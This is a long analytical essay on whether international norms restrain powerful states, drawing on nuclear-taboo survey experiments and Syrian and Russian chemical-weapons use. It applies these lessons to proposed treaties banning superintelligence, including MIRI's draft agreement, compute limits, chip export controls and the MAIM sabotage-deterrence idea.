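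Goddard and Larkin see a similar risk with nuclear weapons. If people object to them mainly because they kill civilians, a government with small, accurate warheads could present a nuclear strike as consistent with the norm.

A norm's survival should also reassure us only so far. Erickson points out that some norms persist even though states regularly break them, such as those against torture and attacks on civilians.

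### What Americans say about using nuclear weapons

The most direct challenge to the nuclear taboo comes from survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their answers. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria, and to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both had the same chance of success, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. The team concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness.

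Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) tested support for a nuclear strike with much graver moral consequences. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017), in July 2015 a representative sample of Americans read a news story in which Iran attacked a US warship and Congress declared war. The president could invade, which would probably kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to end the war. Some participants read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians and others that it would kill 2 million. In each group, just over 59 per cent said they would approve of the strike. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was unlikely to be a serious constraint on a president in wartime.

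War on the Rocks reported that participants preferred the ground war to the option that killed 2 million, although most would still have backed a president who chose that option. Some of the 59 per cent were therefore supporting a decision they would not have made themselves. Approval was higher for a conventional attack that killed 100,000 civilians. That is appalling for the norm protecting civilians, but it also suggests that some specific reluctance about nuclear weapons remains.

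Defenders of the taboo have other replies. In *The Trump Taboo Test*, Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected that such experiments use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment with added questions and arguments about ethics and law and, according to Goddard and Larkin, found that norms against targeting civilians had a significant constraining effect. Sagan and Valentino later moved partway toward this view. In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (2025), they studied what makes messages against nuclear use effective. According to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, Sagan's research centre at Stanford, their work shows that attitudes shift with the arguments people meet in the press. In a real crisis, though, people would also hear arguments for a strike.

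The latest large test offers some evidence for both sides. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) presented versions of the Iran story to 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024, varying the number of US soldiers expected to die in the ground war. About 70 per cent of all choices were for continuing that war. But support for a nuclear bomb that would kill 100,000 Iranians rose from 13.8 per cent, when the story gave no figure for American deaths, to 50 per cent when it gave 40,000. For a bomb that would kill 2 million, support rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. If people considered nuclear use unthinkable, the number of soldiers at risk should have made little difference.

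This does not show that support has fallen since 2015. The new survey asked which option people preferred, while the 59 per cent figure measured approval of a president's decision. The new survey also drew its participants from a paid online panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, not from a representative sample.

Another result matters more for how governments decide. Participants who had first seen only the bomb that would kill 2 million people were later given a third option, a bomb that would kill 100,000. Total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent, because the smaller bomb now looked moderate. One participant called it "kind of like a bargain". The advisers who draw up a president's options could weaken a norm in the same way, without arguing against it.

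These findings may not apply to leaders. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, notes that if public support for nuclear use is high and easily changed, non-use may depend on the restraint of elites. Other research has found strong aversion among elites even when a nuclear strike would bring major military advantages. But public opinion can also sway leaders, either against breaking the taboo or towards it. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, researchers asked British members of parliament and British and American government employees to advise on an Iranian chemical attack that had killed thousands of troops. Those who read that 81 per cent of the public supported a nuclear response were more willing to recommend one than those who read that 81 per cent opposed it. When the scenario was retaliation for a North Korean nuclear attack, public opinion clearly influenced only the British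 government employees.

### Punishment as condemnation

One tradition judges punishment by what it expresses, so expelling a few diplomats from a strong state's embassies can matter even if it does little damage. Wagner and Werner (2018), in *War and punitivity under anarchy*, draw on the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought an important function of criminal law was to remind a society which values it shares. They also cite the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between a fine, which a person can treat as the price of doing something, and a punishment, which also expresses disapproval.

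Proponents argue that when a state breaks a rule, other governments wonder whether anyone still takes the rule seriously. If many of them publicly condemn the violation, each learns that the others still do. Governments that were keeping the rule then have less reason to prepare for its collapse, and officials who object to breaking the rule can still cite it.

This also bears on the problem that each state would rather let others do the punishing. Wagner and Werner cite experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which people punished those who failed to cooperate even though they gained nothing material by it. Voters who feel this way may push a government into sanctions that it would reject if it considered only its trade losses. However, experiments on volunteers may not predict how a cabinet will act, and anger at a distant violation can fade long before the sanctions stop costing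 money.

Punishing one violation can also mean committing another. After the missile strikes on Syria in April 2018, the White House argued that unpunished chemical attacks encourage dangerous regimes to expand their arsenals. Wagner and Werner note that the strikes would hardly fit any accepted exception to the UN Charter's ban on force. If states respond with only weak condemnation, however, the violator may take it as a sign that nothing worse is coming. Condemnation is probably the strongest evidence for a norm when it comes from the violator's own allies, because they have something to lose by speaking, while a rival would have complained anyway.

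### What would count against the defenders

Treating compliance as proof of a norm is circular, as Finnemore and Sikkink warned. If denials and excuses also count as signs of respect for the norm, almost any behaviour confirms the theory. Constructivists do accept that widespread, persistent violation without excuses is enough to show that a norm has failed.

That warning would come very late, but the separate mechanisms can be tested earlier. Government archives can show why leaders rejected a forbidden option. If the records of Korea and similar crises mentioned only retaliation, shortages of bombs or a lack of good targets, and never what was acceptable, Tannenwald's explanation would be much weaker. The best test cases are strong states that had a use for the forbidden weapon and no reason to fear retaliation in kind. If such states nearly always used it, the sceptics would be right about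 the states that matter most. The view of punishment as condemnation would be wrong if violations that many governments condemned were copied as often as violations they ignored. Studies of norm robustness could test this.

Russia's nuclear threats since its 2022 invasion of Ukraine test the norm against nuclear use, because repeated threats by a great power might make such use seem normal. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication* describes an experiment by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco that found Russian opinion on using nuclear weapons against NATO countries had stayed stable. In Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 64 per cent of Russians opposed even a demonstration nuclear explosion. *Investigating the strength of the "nuclear taboo" after Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (2026) enrolled 13,200 people in the United States,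 Britain, France, Israel and India to repeat experiments from before the invasion, but the summary presented in June 2026 gives no results. A marked rise in support for nuclear use across those countries would be evidence that a powerful state can weaken a norm just by threatening to break it. The Russian results suggest otherwise, but they describe the views of citizens whose government represses dissent and may not care what they think.

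## The case for AI agreements backed by trade controls, force and shared fear

Some advocates of an AI treaty accept much of what sceptics say about norms. They don't expect promises or other governments' disapproval to stop a government from building superintelligence, so they want to make cheating unattractive or physically impossible. In the sceptics' model, a state breaks a rule when the gain it expects exceeds the penalty it expects. Fear of the technology would reduce the expected gain, sanctions and force would raise the expected penalty, and control of AI chips could leave a state unable to cheat even if it wanted to.

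### Leaders who expect to die

In his April 2026 essay, Yudkowsky uses the Cold War as his precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union hated each other, but they cooperated on many measures against the spread of nuclear weapons because leaders on both sides dreaded a nuclear war. He thinks similar fear could hold an AI treaty together, because a president who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own family, gains nothing by building it in secret. Sceptics also credit fear with preventing nuclear war, so they can't easily dismiss this part of the argument.

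How much a leader must fear extinction to hold back depends on the odds the leader sees. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Suppose the prize is worth 100. At those odds, the gamble looks worthwhile unless the leader counts extinction as a loss of more than 1,900. At even odds, any loss above 100 would deter the leader. Yudkowsky and his co-author think disaster is close to certain with present methods, a belief that would deter almost anyone who shared it. Many experts put the chance of extinction nearer 10 per cent, and governments would need persuading even of that.

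Fear may also fail to restrain a leader who is sure of the danger, if a rival is going to build the system anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds back survives. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of making the attempt. If I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 10 per cent, the prize must exceed 9,100 to justify a first strike. Doubling the damage to 2,000 raises this to 18,100, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive.

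In an AI race, the state that comes second loses everything if the winner controls its AI, and is destroyed along with everyone else if the winner doesn't, so holding back no longer makes a state safer. If the risk of disaster is the same whichever state wins, a worse disaster gives states no more reason to hold back.

Fear alone may not produce restraint, because holding back is dangerous if a rival continues. A treaty can make it safe by getting both sides to stop. But a frightened leader would also have a strong reason to abandon the treaty if they suspected the other side of cheating, so its advocates want unusually intrusive verification.

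### What the draft agreement would ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, has published a full draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would promise not to build superintelligence. Because nobody knows how much training would produce it, they would also limit the amount of training, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. The times below are for the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, running at full speed.

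| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to 2 minutes | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | Up to 3 hours | Up to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | Longer than that | Longer than that |

Further training of an existing model would have a stricter limit, 10²³ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so training another model on that scale would be illegal. Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares it to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory.

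Scher and colleagues' draft would also restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips, while leaving room for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Each year, developers have needed only about a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same capability. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and no inspector would have to approve it. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think the ban would fail otherwise.

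American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and give written approval before each monitored training run. A technical body would track chips, and both countries would continue to gather their own intelligence. Members could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would have to agree to each request. The host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and no country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

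### From sanctions to air strikes

If a government or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those measures failed, or there was no time for them, a member with credible evidence could hack the project, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. The draft requires any attack to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and may not use the attack to annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each attack, but members don't need the Council's permission first.

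Treaties usually leave such threats unspoken. Yudkowsky wants this one stated plainly because he thinks lawful force works best when everyone can predict and avoid it. By one account, he writes, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic warnings for weakness. A reader replied that Hitler had relied on his foreign minister, who had convinced himself that the British were bluffing. If the reader is right, plainer words might not have helped, since the Germans had misjudged Britain's will to fight.

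Yudkowsky applies his argument to North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats explain that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, because it would expect to be destroyed. This partly answers the sceptics' objection that nobody would dare strike a nuclear power, but North Korea is far weaker than the countries threatening it.

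The precedents Scher and colleagues cite are Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They acknowledge that precedents show only that states can take such measures, not that the measures will work. Their legal argument is weaker because it relies on the right of self-defence, and training an AI model isn't an armed attack. Members could agree to tolerate such strikes on each other, but they couldn't waive the rights of a country that never joined.

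### Enforcing it without every country

A pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, according to Scher and colleagues. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the pause might last a couple of years. MIRI argues in a separate post that a coalition could still enforce the ban if some countries did not join, because those countries would struggle to get the chips.

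American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. It depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make, and three Korean and American companies dominate the supply of the memory these chips need. If China, the United States and its close allies all joined an agreement, MIRI thinks an outside country would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. The chips it already owned would gradually break or become obsolete.

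Members would offer outsiders access to supervised computing clusters and help with monitoring costs to encourage them to join. They would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out, and researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work would risk arrest.

This plan reduces the problem that every state would rather leave the punishing to others. An oil embargo fails if enough countries keep buying, but a chip embargo needs the cooperation of only the few governments that host the key companies. Those governments would still lose a lot of export revenue.

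Smuggling is also a problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Anyone who gathered 100,000 of them in one place could reach the prohibited level of training in about three hours. Worldwide tracking should make smuggling harder than it is under current export controls, but it would have to find the chips already in circulation.

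The plan looks strongest against a country that has few chips and can't make more. It looks much weaker if China refuses to join, since China is trying to build every part of the supply chain itself. MIRI also warns that a government might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before anyone stopped it. Other governments might then abandon the agreement and join the race.

Not every advocate of a ban emphasises military force. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) lists export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as ways to deter outsiders. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, answers doubts about great-power cooperation by noting that people also doubted nuclear nonproliferation, yet nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. But several countries built nuclear weapons during those years,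 and he fears the building of superintelligence itself.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that doesn't need a treaty. They expect that if one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every state knows this, none has much reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

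A rival would start with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Governments would not have to sign anything or agree in advance on what is forbidden. Each would decide for itself which projects were dangerous enough to attack, and other AI development could continue. This suits rivals who don't trust each other, but one government might attack a project that another considers harmless.

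MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay from April 2025, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that its main weakness is the red line. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at a project in which thousands of AIs do fully automated AI research. But companies are automating research gradually, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Foreign spies would also have to judge how far the state had got. Under MAIM, the threat of attack is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a government can't make a precise threat until it knows what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is named for this problem.

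In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI also note that AI projects would need security strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from getting their technology, but weak enough for foreign governments to spy on and sabotage the projects. Few companies could aim for that level.

Sabotage might also only delay a project, because developers who notice a problem can return to a saved copy of the model and continue from there. According to the MIRI essay, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the few tabletop exercises the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this slowed the work without stopping it. A state that hopes to dominate the world may accept a delay, so its rivals would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI. *Against racing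 to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend deterrence partly as a prediction. They argue that no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into a permanent advantage, so threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone plans for them, and the right measures could make that dangerous situation more stable. This is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it doesn't show that the threat would deter anyone.

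The MIRI essay recommends moving the red line back to something easier to see, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. States would then threaten to attack much the same activities that the draft treaty bans, and MAIM would lose the advantage of leaving most AI development alone.

### How an agreement would end

Governments are more likely to sign an agreement if they know how they could leave it. The MIRI draft has no end date, and the pause could last for decades. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, a standard condition in arms control treaties. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and afterwards the others could still attack it if it began a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues have in mind North Korea, which withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation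 Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper from July 2026, examines when governments should relax limits on AI. Finke reviewed arms control and environmental treaties, including START, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None specified conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Finke looks for conditions that reflect the true level of risk, that everyone can verify, that leave states enough freedom and that have worked before. Meeting all four criteria at once is hard. Everyone can check whether a fixed date has passed, but AI may still be unsafe by then. A panel of experts could judge the risk better, though governments might not accept its verdict.

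Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit on training, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Governments wouldn't have to settle the hardest question before signing, but companies could spend the five years preparing to race as soon as the limits expired.

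Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a third of what MIRI proposes. Finke gives the example of a country outside the agreement suddenly obtaining enough chips to catch up. The fastest major AI data centre so far took about four months to build, so a longer notice period might leave members unable to respond in time. But a short notice period would also help a member that simply wanted to race. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

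### Enforcing it against the United States or China

These plans are most believable when the violator is a country like North Korea. The United States and China would have to enforce the agreement against each other, but the Executive Council in the MIRI draft decides by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory or a ruling that it had cheated. The great powers insisted on a similar veto when they founded the UN.

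The draft's remedy is to let members act without the Council. Since each country keeps its own intelligence services and may act on its own evidence, a veto would protect a cheat from an official verdict but not from sanctions, sabotage or an air strike. However, the threat of a strike may not be credible. Suppose an American president thinks that bombing a secret Chinese project would have a 15 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, and considers that as bad as the project killing everyone. Bombing would end the risk from the project, so the threat makes sense only if the president puts that risk above 15 per cent. China's leaders would also have to believe that the president was that frightened, even though they evidently were not.

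Proponents reply that a country whose leaders understood the danger wouldn't cheat. *If Anyone Builds It* expects a coalition of frightened great powers to change any unconvinced leader's mind about the risks of going ahead. This is plausible if the leader's country is medium-sized, but less so if it is the United States or China, because the coalition would then have lost one of the two members it was built around.

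Scher and colleagues also suggest ways to make cheating harder without bombing. The United States and China could install switches in each other's large chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. Chips could also need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or members could put important clusters in third countries that could confiscate them. The draft mentions these measures as options but doesn't include them. They would make the threat of enforcement much more believable, because shutting down a cluster is less likely to start a war than bombing it. But each government would give its main rival power over machines its economy might depend on, and the rival could use that power during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan. The switches also wouldn't work on chips a government had hidden.

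Without such switches, each country could still respond to cheating by restarting its own programme. That would hurt a cheating country that feared an AI race, but not one that expected to win it. Finke assumes that neither side can shut down the other's AI development, and concludes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That incentive would be strongest if countries with advanced AI still gained from trading with countries without it, which Finke considers uncertain. An agreement designed to work even if countries had little respect for norms could therefore depend on how much its two strongest members cared about being seen to break a norm.

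## What Syria and Russia paid for using chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are the best-documented case for testing whether powerful states face few consequences for breaking norms. Russia could use its Security Council veto to protect both Syria and itself, and inspectors, laboratories and intelligence services have published a great deal about what both governments did.

### The rule, and how little Iraq paid for breaking it

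The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its 193 members to use any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether a nerve agent or a common industrial chemical such as chlorine. It allows police to use tear gas on rioters but forbids armies to use it "as a method of warfare". A soldier who drops a tear-gas grenade into a trench therefore breaks the Convention, though few people would consider this as bad as a nerve-agent attack on a town.

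In the 1980s, before the Convention existed, Iraq repeatedly broke the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons, by using them against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish citizens. *Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims* (Horschig and Tezcür, 2021) describes a muted response. The United States valued its relations with Iraq and held both Iran and Iraq responsible, although nobody had conclusive evidence that Iran used chemical weapons systematically. Three Security Council resolutions asked both sides to observe the Protocol without directly accusing Iraq. Iraq had no veto, but it had powerful friends who did not want Iran to win the war. Even a modest penalty for Syria or Russia would be more than what Iraq faced.

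### How Syria lost its declared weapons

In August 2012 President Obama warned Syria's ruler, Bashar al-Assad, that moving or using a lot of chemical weapons would cross a "red line". By June 2013 the White House had concluded that Assad's forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, several times on a small scale. Assad faced no visible consequences for these attacks. On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, three days after UN investigators had arrived in the capital to look into earlier reports. The investigators confirmed a relatively large attack on civilians, including children, but did not say who had carried it out (McCormack 2016, *Chemical Weapons and Other Atrocities*). The United States blamed Assad, while Syria and Russia blamed the rebels.

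Russia had made clear it would block any UN authorisation of force, so Obama threatened to strike without one and asked Congress to approve. On 9 September his secretary of state, John Kerry, said that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over his entire stockpile within a week. Russia took up the idea and pressed Assad to accept, and Syria soon agreed to join the Convention. By June 2014 ships had carried away about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Richard Price, the historian of the chemical weapons taboo, argued in Good Authority (2017) that the deal removed far more weapons than bombing would have.

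The loss of Assad's chemical arsenal was the heaviest penalty either state suffered, even though Russia's veto protected Syria in the Security Council. It was possible because the United States threatened to act without the Council, and Russia preferred losing the arsenal to seeing American missiles hit Assad's forces. But Assad stayed in power, and no court tried anyone for the deaths in Ghouta.

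### Chlorine, vetoes and missile strikes

Reports of chlorine bombs began in 2014. The deal had not removed Syria's chlorine because the chemical has many civilian uses. In 2016 a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW, the first in Syria with a mandate to name culprits, found the government responsible for at least three attacks and Islamic State for one. Russia rejected the findings and vetoed Security Council action against Syria, often together with China. Price thought this failure to respond had encouraged Assad to continue.

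In April 2017, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base from which it said the attack was launched, but Syrian aircraft were using the base again within days. A year later, an attack on Douma, near Damascus, reportedly killed over 40 people, according to RAND's *A Norm in Crisis* (2018). The United States, Britain and France responded by firing 105 missiles at three sites they linked to the chemical weapons programme.

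Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer after that. The strikes may have helped, but so may Assad's military gains. His forces took Douma within days of the attack and were retaking territory in much of the country, so they had less use for gas.

Russia used its veto in November 2017 to end the joint investigation. In June 2018 OPCW members, none of whom has a veto there, voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation name perpetrators itself. Its investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. In April 2021 members voted by 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any state. In January 2023 the OPCW attributed the Douma attack to Assad's forces, as the UK government's *Use of Chemical Weapons in Douma, Syria* (2023) records. The veto therefore only delayed attribution, but a finding made almost five years after an attack is unlikely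 to influence how the war is fought.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. They had plenty of reasons to fight him apart from his chemical weapons, so his fall does not count as a penalty for using them. It did reveal how much he had hidden. *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (Al-Monitor, 2026) describes the first destruction of Syrian chemical weapons since 2014. The 42 aerial bombs came from stocks that Assad had never declared, according to the head of the OPCW in *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). In November 2026, the Syrian state news agency announced that a chemical missile had also been destroyed, according to *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

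The 2013 deal was less complete than its supporters hoped, because the Syrian government kept undeclared bombs until it fell, despite inspections. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026) reports that the new authorities also want to hold people responsible for the attacks. Assad fled to Russia, which had protected him in the Security Council and now protects him from arrest.

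### Salisbury and Navalny

In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent, a type that Soviet scientists had developed, against Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. He and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later came into contact with the poison and died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the substance but did not name a culprit. British prosecutors charged two Russian military intelligence officers in 2018 and a third in 2021, but none has stood trial.

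Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats. The United States expelled 60 and closed Russia's consulate in Seattle. According to RAND, more than two dozen other countries also expelled Russian diplomats. The response was unusually broad, but Russia expelled diplomats in return, so the countries that punished it also lost staff.

Two years later someone poisoned Alexei Navalny, Russia's best-known opposition politician, with another Novichok agent. He recovered in Germany, went home and died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Russia attributed his death to natural causes. *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), published by the Swedish government on 14 February, reports that the five countries' national laboratories found a lethal toxin in samples from his body that does not occur naturally in Russia.

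Laboratory tests can identify a poison, but they can't show who administered it. The five governments inferred that Russia was responsible because the state had the means, motive and opportunity to poison Navalny while he was its prisoner. The inference is strong because he was under guard in a penal colony, but it comes from governments that already opposed Russia over Ukraine. They reported the breach to the OPCW and also accused Russia of violating the treaty on biological weapons. The UK government's *UK confirms Russia poisoned Navalny in prison with rare toxin* also states that Russia had not destroyed all its chemical weapons by 2017, despite claiming that it had.

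Britain imposed sanctions nearly five months later, on 6 July 2026. The UK government's *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny* names seven people and two research institutes it links to the poisons. Britain had already sanctioned a third institute in October 2020. Such sanctions may make foreign travel and purchases harder for the scientists involved, but they have little effect on the officials who would have ordered a killing.

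### Gas on the battlefield in Ukraine

Russia's use of chemicals in Ukraine is on a much larger scale. In July 2025 the Dutch Ministry of Defence published findings from two Dutch intelligence services and Germany's foreign intelligence service. The services confirmed that Russian forces were using chloropicrin, a choking agent, as well as tear gas. They also found that the use of both had become standard practice and that Russia's military leadership supported it. In May 2024 the US State Department had accused Russia of using the same two kinds of agent, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Ukraine war*.

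Ukraine attributes at least three deaths directly to these chemicals. That figure understates the harm, because the gas drives soldiers out of cover, where conventional weapons kill them.

The OPCW has established less. In November 2024, it confirmed for the first time that tear gas had been found in areas of active fighting, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kyiv urges 'decisive action' after report on banned chemical weapons* (2024). A second report, described in the French Foreign Ministry's *Ukraine* (2025), confirmed tear gas in three incidents from October 2024, and a third report followed. The reports did not identify which side had used the gas, although OPCW members had equipped the organization to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. According to Forces News' *Alleged use of chemical weapons*, the OPCW explained that nobody had asked it to conduct a full investigation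 in Ukraine.

It is harder to tell whether Russian use is still growing. In a statement to the OPCW, Ukraine (2025) reported more than 9,905 cases from February 2023 to June 2025, and 2,591 soldiers who had sought medical care. Germany's statement of 11 March 2026 gave a total of over 12,500 cases (Korczynski, 2026), and by November 2026 Ukraine's total had passed 14,000. At face value, these figures work out to an average of about 340 cases a month up to June 2025, 310 a month from then to March 2026, and 180 a month after that.

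The apparent slowdown may not be real, because the totals are rounded and don't all start from the same date, and soldiers under fire won't record every grenade. Still, the figures don't show that attacks kept becoming more frequent in 2026. The Dutch and German intelligence services had warned in 2025 that Russia's use of chemical weapons was intensifying, but part of their concern was the move to a stronger agent, which a count of cases doesn't measure. The safest reading is that Russia moved beyond tear gas and has continued to use chemical weapons on a large scale.

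Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reports in *莫斯科正在與禁化武組織積極開展合作以調查烏方使用有毒物質的情況* (2026) that Moscow has asked the OPCW to send experts to Russia to help investigate alleged Ukrainian use of toxic substances. Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's envoy to the organisation, also claimed that Ukraine has a system for producing them. Ukraine says its forces do not use the gas grenades found at the front. An OPCW visit would give outsiders better evidence than Tarabrin's word for judging his claims.

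### The OPCW's November 2026 conference

Shortly before OPCW members met in The Hague on 23 November 2026, Ukraine circulated a 79-page report in which it said that a Russian drone had dropped a tear-gas grenade into a Ukrainian trench in September 2024. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) reports that OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed tear gas in samples from the scene. Fenbert's *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW also found that Ukraine's methods met its technical standards. But it was Ukraine, not the OPCW, that concluded Russian forces were responsible.

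Russia's envoy dismissed the report, saying it relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026). Ukrainian prosecutors have named a Russian commander as a suspect in a related series of attacks, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026). They are unlikely to bring him to court while he stays in Russia.

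On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union told Russia to stop using banned chemical agents and called for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. Nasz Dziennik's *Ponad 30 państw potępiło Rosję za stosowanie zakazanych środków chemicznych* (2026) lists the signatories as the EU's members, Ukraine, Britain, Norway, Iceland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. The United States is not on the list, although it had made the same accusation two years earlier. Russia's partners are not on it either, and their criticism would have been stronger evidence for the norm.

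Russia also lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, the 41-member body that oversees the organisation's staff and compliance with the Convention. It had always held a seat until the November 2023 election, when it received 65 votes, one fewer than it needed. It lost again with 56 votes in 2024 and 51 in 2025, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*. In 2026 it received 46, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to Ukrinform's *Росія вчетверте поспіль не пройшла до Виконавчої ради Організації із заборони хімзброї* (2026).

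Russia evidently minds being excluded from the OPCW Executive Council. It has stood for election every year, and in 2023 it complained of Western "blackmail" and threats, according to China Daily. In 2024 Tarabrin argued that Russia deserved a seat because it had destroyed the world's largest chemical arsenal and had almost 37 per cent of the declared sites in Eastern Europe that the OPCW inspects. He called its exclusion evidence of a crisis in the organisation, according to TASS's *Russia fails to get seat at OPCW Executive Council*.

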